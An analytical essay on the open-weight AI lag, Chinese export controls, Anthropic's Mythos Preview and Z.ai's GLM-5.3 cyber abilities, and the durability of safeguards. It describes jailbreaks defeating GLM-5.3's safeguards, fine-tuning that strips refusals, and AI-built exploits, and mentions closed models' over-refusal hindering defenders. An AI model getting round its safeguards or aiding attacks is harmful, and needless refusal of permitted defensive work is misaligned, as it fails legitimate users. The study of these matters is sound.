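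If so, structured access itself helps competitors catch up, because a company that sells access to its best model also sells the answers that a rival needs for training. Limiting accounts and hiding the model's reasoning make this slower and more expensive. Withholding the model from the public would slow rivals more, but ordinary customers would also have to wait for it. Under this explanation, open-weight developers should take longest to match abilities that laboratories share with only a few partners.

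### Whether Chinese developers keep publishing

A model could match the frontier without its weights being published, so the lag in open weights depends on whether capable developers want to publish and whether their governments let them. Cheung and Wang describe open release as Beijing's deliberate response to the chip shortage. It gives Chinese chipmakers a model to design for and exploits the United States' lack of legal tools for regulating published weights.

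Beijing also has reasons to limit open releases. On 17 July, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to seize a "historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but he also called for monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI secure. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* warns against reading the speech as support for open weights regardless of safety. Days before the speech, Reuters had reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) notes that the options included barring public release.

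On 16 October the Chinese government published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote that the draft could be a turning point in Beijing's long support for open models. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) identifies the highest-ranked models as a target. If the rules stopped Chinese companies from posting such models for download, they would remove the main source of open weights near the frontier.

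China's draft export controls are milder than the headlines suggest. AsiaOne reports that most AI technology would remain free to export, open-source exports would get simplified licensing, and the controls would not cover anything already public. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the outright bans would cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence, government or critical infrastructure. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry presents the revision as routine and not aimed at any particular country. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the draft appeared.

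Like Shevlane, the draft distinguishes between using a model and having its files. It covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but exempts foreigners who use a model through an API, website or app. Beijing would thus let Chinese companies sell the use of their best models while it decided who could have the files. Cheung and Wang expect a tiered system in which developers release basic models freely, frontier models go through a security review, and the most sensitive models stay in China.

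### What would lengthen the lead, or end it

Raschka's figures suggest roughly how much longer the lag would be if Chinese developers stopped publishing. On 3 December the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind the frontier and the best American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Without the Chinese models, the lag would have been almost twice as long. It might have been longer still if Amazon learned from methods that Chinese laboratories published, or shorter if another American company had responded by releasing a stronger model.

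Washington has less direct influence over this than Beijing. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Lawfare, 2026), Khawam argues that controls can still help if governments apply them at the right points. Limits on chips and distillation can delay the next model but cannot withdraw Kimi K3.1 Pro.

If Cloutier and colleagues are right about cycles, a research advance at a closed laboratory would also lengthen the lead for a time. But they expect rivals to work out each advance eventually, and so far rivals have done so faster in each era than in the one before.

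The lead could end much more suddenly than it grows. An open-weight developer might make the next advance, or a frontier company might publish the weights of its best model. Thieves could also steal a closed model's weights, and the indices would not reflect the theft until someone published them.

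## What the lead bought: from Claude Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

A lead of several months helps only if defenders use it. One lead in 2026 is the fullest test so far of the argument that delay gives society time to prepare, because it had a fairly clear start and finish. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could break into well-protected software on its own, and gave it only to defenders. On 28 August Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which did nearly as well in Anthropic's tests of the same ability.

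### A model for defenders only

To break into a computer through a software flaw, an attacker has to find the flaw and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the owner would not allow. Earlier Claude models were much better at finding flaws than at writing exploits. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview could write exploits and combine the pieces into a complete attack. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives this ability as one of Anthropic's main reasons for not releasing the model to the public.

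Instead, Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, which gave access to the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, the project later added about 150 more, in over 15 countries. In May, Anthropic predicted that many companies would soon have similar models, and it wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before then.

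Some security specialists already thought this was futile. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, published on 26 June, Uren (2026) called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urged governments to concentrate on securing their systems. His main example was a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The man gave vague instructions and carelessly edited his CV on a hacked server. The two models flagged only ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions. Uren thought Qwen 3.6, which people can run at home, would have worked just as well for the man.

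The example is good evidence that ordinary break-ins no longer require the best model, but it is less relevant to Mythos Preview, whose new ability was writing exploits for difficult targets. Uren himself noted that Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model from January, was worse at finding and exploiting flaws than the closed models available then. In June, Glasswing's partners still had an advantage in that work.

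### Z.ai waits two weeks

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits.

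During the two weeks, selected security partners tried the model under Z.ai's control while the company tested and strengthened its safeguards. Z.ai also offered to scan open source projects for bugs. It said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. Baptista and Chen, writing for Reuters, describe the launch as a challenge to Anthropic's restrictions. Z.ai argued that small security teams and open source developers should have advanced defensive tools too.

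This was a staged release like GPT-2's, except that Z.ai kept control of the model file for two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts these temporary limits with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their strongest hacking models. Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which could write exploits, over two weeks, compared with the nine months OpenAI took for GPT-2.

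Two weeks may be enough to test a model but is too short to protect much software. Researchers who find a flaw usually give the software's maker 90 days to fix it before they publish the details. Z.ai also acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 after the release, so the delay was most useful to the partners who had access during it.

OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman issued a warning on 17 August, three days after the announcement, during a wider debate over whether open-weight models with advanced hacking skills are too dangerous to publish. Z.ai published the weights on schedule. Only weeks before Brockman's warning, OpenAI had signed the July letter against premature restrictions. The two positions are compatible, since the letter acknowledged that open weights carry real risks, but together they show how hard it was to turn concern about one model into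 a rule.

### How long the lead lasted

There are 143 days between 7 April and 28 August, or a little under five months. Other ways of counting give different answers:

- **Until Z.ai had the model:** Z.ai and its partners were using GLM-5.3 by 14 August, at most 129 days after Anthropic's announcement.
- **Until an open-weight model could find flaws as well:** SecureWorld's *Alert* reported that GLM-5.2 had already matched Mythos at this. Z.ai published that model's weights on 16 June, after 70 days.
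- **By overall cyber ability:** The lag of six to seven months on Epoch AI's cyber index puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of January or February. Anthropic had not yet announced Mythos Preview then, so by this measure GLM-5.3 had not caught up with it.

The 143 days are therefore best understood as the lead in one ability, writing exploits. This lead falls within the four to seven months that AISI estimated for open-weight models in July.

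### More than 10,000 flaws, but few known fixes

Six weeks after the launch, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. Some partners fixed their own code quickly. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. According to Epoch AI, Palo Alto Networks estimated that frontier models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, and one of its releases contained more than five times the usual number of patches. But Anthropic's report did not give the total number of flaws that partners had fixed.

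Anthropic reported that its own scan of over 1,000 open source projects with Mythos Preview had found 23,019 possible flaws by 22 May. The model rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of those and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were high or critical. If the rest are confirmed at the same rate, the scan found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws.

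The maintainers of these projects, many of them volunteers, then had to make the repairs. The table's May figures for reports and fixes are from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the September figures are from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

| Open source flaws, all severities | 22 May | Early September |
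|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,550 |
| Known fixes | 97 | 202 or 421 |

Both September counts of fixes come from Anthropic, which listed 202 in its detailed ledger and claimed 421 on its dashboard. Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, could not reconcile them. Even the higher count is less than 2 per cent of the possible flaws and about a sixth of those maintainers had heard about. Z.ai had published GLM-5.3 only days before, so most of what Mythos Preview had found in open source software was probably still unfixed when the lead ended.

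The dashboard figures imply about three fixes a day between May and September. At that pace, maintainers would need more than three years to repair 3,900 serious flaws, even if they ignored all the others. The real pace may be higher, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Anthropic noted in May that most maintainers were still within the usual 90-day window. By September, however, that window had closed for the flaws it reported in May.

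The delay starts before maintainers hear about a flaw, because a person first has to reproduce each finding, check its severity and write a report. Maintainers then take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. Several told Anthropic they were short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. In 18 cases, somebody had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

The totals also exaggerate the danger. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude called 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers agreed on only 51.3 per cent. The developer of curl, a program that transfers files over the internet, received five reports from Mythos and judged one to be a genuine security flaw. By September Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had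 been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic said it withheld details because attackers could use them before people had updated their software.

A patch protects only the people who install it, and none of these figures shows how many have. The lead probably made the partners' own products more secure, because the same company could find a flaw, fix it and send out the update. In volunteer-run projects, it mostly produced a backlog of reports.

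One comparison suggests that access to Mythos Preview was not what held back repairs. In three weeks, businesses used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could pay to use, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. That is about five times as many as the highest count of open source fixes from Anthropic's scan after five months. The flaws the businesses fixed may have been less serious, but they did not have to persuade outside maintainers to fix them. More staff for open source maintainers might therefore have achieved as much as a longer lead. Anthropic did begin supporting a programme that helps maintainers handle bug reports.

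### How close GLM-5.3 came

On 29 September, Anthropic published its own study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". The study ran two benchmarks in isolated test environments, and Vonk (2026) summarises the results in *Open weights, no brakes*.

The first was ExploitBench, in which a model tries to build a complete exploit for a known flaw in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Chance could easily explain a difference of six. Anthropic counted complete exploits, so these results are not comparable with Z.ai's own ExploitBench scores, which average the model's progress across 41 tasks, according to Z.ai's download page.

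The second benchmark had 100 tasks based on open source projects. To succeed, a model had to take full control of which instructions a program carries out. GLM-5.3 managed this in 4 per cent of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6 per cent, while Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 failed every time. Anthropic interprets this as GLM-5.3 crossing a threshold that its predecessor had not reached. Four successes are limited evidence for that, but an informal test also supports it. A researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

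Fasano and colleagues also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards and got past them with simple techniques in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious users can do, though they acknowledged that it can also help defenders. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had justified Glasswing by predicting that such a model would appear, so it had an interest in the result, but it had less reason to show that a free model nearly matched one it had kept from the public.

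Twelve days earlier, on 17 September, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had published an assessment that ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. This supports Anthropic's account of the model's ability but does not establish how close it came to Mythos Preview. CAISI's parent agency, NIST (2026), had reported in July that GLM-5.2 might be harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, though jailbreak resistance offers little protection against people who run the model themselves.

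In October, groups outside the two companies tested GLM-5.3 and found it a large step for open-weight models. The AI security company Irregular ran it through 13 multi-stage simulated attacks, and it completed three at least once. This was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, though still behind the leading closed ones, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) reported that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code. Defenders with access to newer closed models therefore still had better tools than GLM-5.3, but no longer had an ability that attackers lacked.

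### When a fix helps the attacker

An experiment by Epoch AI in the autumn showed another problem with using a lead to repair software. Mozilla puts security fixes into Firefox's public source code before it sends the updated browser to users. Anyone who recognises a fix can work out the flaw behind it and attack people who do not have the update yet. This used to take considerable skill and time.

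*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could build such exploits for about $1,000 of computing. Epoch AI gave the model a version of Firefox, some simple tools and the information that was public when Mozilla released that version. According to *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026), the model then worked without further help and built working attacks on all six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack let a website read a visitor's files as soon as the page loaded. Epoch AI told Mozilla, which closed the hole in Firefox 159 on 27 October. A similar attempt on Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed, according to a Russian Linux news site.

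Firefox was one of the products that had gained most from Mythos Preview, and GLM-5.3 could still attack it six months later. Mozilla's 271 repairs still helped, since attackers can no longer use those flaws against people who have updated. But a published fix helps defenders only if it reaches users before attackers can exploit the flaw, and attackers can now use a cheap model to turn a fix into an attack within days. A large repair campaign publishes many fixes, so companies have to shorten the time between writing a patch and delivering it.

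### The attacks that followed

On 6 October, 39 days after Z.ai published the weights, Nathan Lambert argued in *The cyber risk discourse is broken* that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview and that there was little public evidence that much had changed. He thought the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos in April. He would have expected more attacks, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk.

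Security specialists called what happened next Black October. Researchers using AI found two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that had been in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, for a decade. The US cybersecurity agency had seen no attacks using the flaws as of 21 October, but by 26 October it had, and it gave civilian federal agencies three days to fix their systems, according to Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*. Hackers linked to China compromised 24 firewalls and got into a network connected to the US government (Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*). Attackers also used PHP2Shell to take password data from a European government body, and left signs that they had used AI agents, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected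 N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026).

Signs of an AI agent do not reveal which model it ran on, so Black October cannot simply be attributed to GLM-5.3. Where investigators did learn what the attackers used in October, hosted services were prominent. A group known as CyberXero stole more than 628,000 records from four Ukrainian organisations with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool (The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026)). Criminals working with two ransomware groups used commercial models, accessed through a hosting service, to target an estimated 62 organisations, with a person approving each step (The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026)).

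Lambert returned to the subject on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He still largely stood by his post but was "nervous about it", and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent period. He gave more credit to people who had predicted instability rather than disaster. He also pointed out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. A criminal using Epoch AI's Firefox exploit, for instance, would have to get victims to visit the website.

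### Why silence is weak evidence

No serious attack had been publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by early October, but we can learn little from this, mainly because such an attack would be hard to attribute. Investigators learned about the ransomware operation from a server the criminals had left exposed, and about the hacker in Addis Ababa from files on a machine he had broken into. A careful attacker who runs GLM-5.3 on private hardware may leave neither such traces nor a log at any AI company. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* describes such private use as the main change open-weight models bring to cybercrime, because it could help criminals at many stages of an attack.

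Attackers also need time to learn how to use a new model, and victims of espionage may take months to notice. An intelligence service that finds a valuable flaw has good reason to save it for later.

A simple calculation shows how little 39 quiet days should change anyone's mind. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that GLM-5.3 is dangerous or harmless. Suppose also that a dangerous model would have a one-in-ten chance of leading to a publicly attributed serious attack in that time, and a harmless one no chance. After hearing of no such attack, the person should lower the probability of danger from 50 per cent to:

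*0.9 / (0.9 + 1) ≈ 47 per cent*

If the chance of a public attribution were one in two, the probability would fall to 33 per cent. These chances are invented, but anyone who treats the silence as reassuring has to argue that one in two is closer to the truth.

Supporters of restricted access cannot claim the silence as a success for Glasswing either. Attackers may have been quiet because defenders had repaired the most important software, but they may equally have had easier options than the kind of exploit that only Mythos Preview and its successors could write. The ransomware campaign, for example, relied heavily on reused passwords, and one password opened a victim's VPN, servers and backups.

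The experience with GLM-5.3 also doesn't settle what would have happened if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. Attackers would have had the model before Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws and before the other partners had searched their own products. By late August those companies had used the 143 days for this work, and most businesses could also use safeguarded models of the same class, such as Fable 5. Lambert's argument is stronger for the open source projects in Anthropic's queue. Most of their flaws were still unfixed in September, so an earlier release would have exposed the projects sooner, but they would not have been much less prepared.

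## Whether downloadable models can keep their safeguards

Z.ai published GLM-5.3 with safeguards, and Fasano and colleagues got past them in most of their tests. Developers would have less reason to keep dangerous models behind a service if they could build protections into the weights that survived whatever users did to them. Otherwise, they have to judge each model as though someone had already removed its safeguards, which strengthens the case for a capability threshold.

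In 2022 Shevlane expected it to be hard to protect a model on the user's own computer, because the developer has little control over what happens there. He still thought the problem deserved work, since some systems, such as self-driving cars, can't rely on an internet connection. He mentioned encrypting the weights, making a model fail when someone alters it, and training a smaller, simpler copy that is harder to adapt. These methods try to prevent almost any modification. Much of the later research tries only to stop people from recovering a dangerous ability, while leaving them free to adapt the model in other ways.

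### Why refusals are easy to undo

Developers usually teach a model to refuse after it has learned most of what it knows. This late training tends to hide abilities without removing them, so a little more training can bring them back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), guidance from Z.ai and the social enterprise Concordia AI, cites research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods for erasing knowledge. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident, for example when a company trains a model on its own harmless documents.

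Researchers have tried two main ways to make protection last:

- **Tamper-resistant training** alters a finished model so that its safeguards take far more work to remove. In one version, circuit breaking, researchers train the model so that dangerous subjects scramble its internal processing.
- **Training-data filtering** removes dangerous material before training starts, so that the model never learns it. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject and can't simply uncover what it already knows.

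### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the filtering of training data on models with 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers, mostly from AISI and the AI research group EleutherAI, first searched the training text for terms associated with biological threats. More than 91 per cent of documents contained fewer than two such terms and passed without further checks. In one version of the filter, a small classifier examined some of the remaining documents and let the harmless ones through. The strictest version removed every document with two or more terms, about 8 per cent of the total. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training.

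They then trained models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), with and without the filter. They compared the models on a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent on this test, compared with 25 per cent for chance, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. On a harder version, in which a model could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models performed as well as the unfiltered one on subjects other than biology.

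Next, O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models, and compared filtering with circuit breaking:

| Attack | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on biology texts | Largely held for 10,000 steps | Gave way much sooner |
| Further training on unrelated text | Held | Failed quickly |
| Supplying the answer in the prompt | Failed | Held |
| Further training, with the answer in the prompt | Failed | Failed |

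Attackers had needed at most a few hundred steps, each a single adjustment of the weights, to undo earlier protections. Models with both protections did best overall, but the last attack defeated every combination.

The 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much computation. Anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. The researchers think an attacker's main obstacle may be finding good training material. The project that supplied their biology texts had spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

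A more worrying failure is that a filtered model can answer questions about a relevant scientific paper if a user supplies it, and many models can now search the web for such papers themselves. O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can find a paper can also read it without the model, so the model would add little. But a stronger model might explain the paper, combine it with others and work out why an experiment failed, which is the help a novice would need. Their models were too weak to show whether this would happen.

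Filtering also suits some dangers better than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxic language, which filtering has failed to suppress reliably in other studies. Filtering is probably a poor fit for hacking too, because hacking draws on general programming skill that no developer would want to leave out. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching filtered models false biology, but it didn't help, and the models often scored higher on the biology test.

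A company with a closed model could make use of this weakness by filtering the model's training data and then letting only trusted users connect the model to a database of the missing material. Tse and colleagues describe a similar idea for open weights, in which developers put selected abilities into separate modules and withhold those modules at release. Researchers have shown this only at small scale. No one has demonstrated the modern successors to Shevlane's encryption method on a frontier model either.

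### OpenAI attacks its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that someone would remove its safeguards. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined a skilled attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best training methods to make the larger gpt-oss model as harmful as they could.

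Further training brought the model's refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without making it less capable. The team then trained one version for biology, giving it a web browser to use, and another for hacking, using 264 puzzles like those in security competitions. They compared both versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and also compared the biology version with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

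In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the others. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests run with SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 and scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1. In hacking, it did worse than o3, and neither model could complete a simulated network attack without hints. The extra training barely helped, because most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too early.

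OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the two questions behind the release decision:

1. Could an attacker fine-tune the model until it reached the level of danger that OpenAI calls High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity? For biology, that means giving novices meaningful extra help in creating known threats. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field.
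2. Would the release significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology? On most tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level.

The first question is whether a model crosses a capability threshold, and the second is about marginal risk. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product released in July 2025, as High capability in biology. It therefore kept a model above the threshold on its own servers and released the weights of one below it, much as advocates of the narrower case had proposed.

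Each question covers a danger that the other would miss. A model might stay below the threshold and still be far better than anything attackers already have. It might also cross the threshold but add little danger because a competitor has already published something as dangerous. In that second case, the low marginal risk would favour release but the threshold would forbid it, a conflict OpenAI did not have to resolve. Wallace and colleagues warn that developers must also consider absolute risk, because a series of small advances could take open-weight models to high or critical levels of danger.

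OpenAI was evaluating a model it hoped to release, although it consulted outside groups, including SecureBio and METR. Its comparison with other open-weight models was cautious in that it probably overstated gpt-oss's lead, because the researchers did not give the other models the same harmful training. But they may have underestimated what gpt-oss could do, because an attacker with more specialised data or better software around the model might have got better results from it.

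The study also tested mild data filtering. OpenAI had removed some hazardous material from the training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. Halving the data on a subject evidently achieves much less than removing it. Most of the altered model's gains in biology came from ending its refusals and improving its use of a browser, which can easily supply information that a filter removed.

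OpenAI's reassuring result from 2025 may not hold for the open-weight models of 2026. CAISI (2026) found GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which came out five months after ChatGPT Agent. The developer of a model like GLM-5.2 could not assume that an altered version would stay below OpenAI's High threshold, although overall ability is not a measure of biological danger.

### A model that refused nothing

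In August 2026 the safety non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 as Z.ai released it. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. It refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

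GLM-5.2 has some safeguards, and CAISI had found it harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. A model may refuse an openly malicious request but help with one that looks professional, which could explain both results. Refusals mainly stop people who would give up after the first one, so neither result matters much to a determined attacker who runs the model privately.

Caution like Opus 4.7's also hinders defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack because closed models would not analyse its logs, and GLM-5.2 might have been just as unhelpful if it had refused as often. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. He says the industry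 "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

Safeguards on closed models fail too. The Next Web reports that testers at the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. But Google and xAI can fix those on their own servers. For people who run downloaded models, Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small classifier that screens text and images. It can help an honest business avoid accidents, but an attacker will not install it.

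### What developers should do before release

Whether a safeguard lasts depends on who is trying to remove it. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) asks developers to describe the attackers they expect before testing. The description should cover six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Developers write it first so that nobody can adjust the assumptions to fit the results, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial.

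It is hard to know what a claim of tamper resistance means without details of the attacker's resources, since a protection that defeats an amateur may not stop a funded team. OpenAI specified its attacker's skills, equipment and budget. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, the attack used a ready-made collection of more than 24,000 documents, which a real attacker might have to assemble.

Zhang also doubts that tests can show a model to be safe. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that, even after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could monitor Opus 4.6 and withdraw it if necessary, but a developer with the same doubt about an open-weight model has to resolve it before publishing the weights.

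Developers of open-weight models need to consider more than one type of attacker, because attackers can share their work. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and groups with resources comparable to the model developer's own. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. If removing a safeguard costs $200,000, only the first team has to pay. Developers therefore need to test safeguards against the most capable people who might share an altered model, and then assess what a novice could do with it.

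Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Its later framework with Concordia AI asks developers to start before training, by filtering the data and estimating how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. Before release, they should give testers full access to the weights, have them try to alter the model for harm, and compare the result with existing tools and models. They should test again after any important change to the data, the training methods or the tools the model can use. Tse and colleagues also want lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, because developers can't monitor them or take them back. The results place a model in one of three zones:

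| Zone | Level of risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone alters the model for harm | Publishes the weights |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with extra protections | Releases in stages, admits vetted users, or hosts the model while it considers publication |
| Red | Unacceptable because the model crosses a red line, for instance in biology | Suspends or postpones the release |

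Z.ai publishes the weights of its leading models, but it has now endorsed much of the case for thresholds, including structured access for models in the framework's yellow zone. The framework is guidance and does not require Z.ai or anyone else to withhold a model.

Tse and colleagues want the most intensive testing for models more capable than the best closed ones, and only light measures for models well below that level. This requirement would shift as closed models improve, so it conflicts with a fixed threshold. Seger and colleagues objected to this kind of moving standard in 2023.

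Staged release is also a weak remedy for a model in the yellow zone, because the last stage is publication, which ends the restrictions that made the risk tolerable. By then the developer needs test results showing that the danger is smaller than feared, or evidence that defenders have had time to reduce it. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, but Z.ai allowed two weeks before publishing the model.
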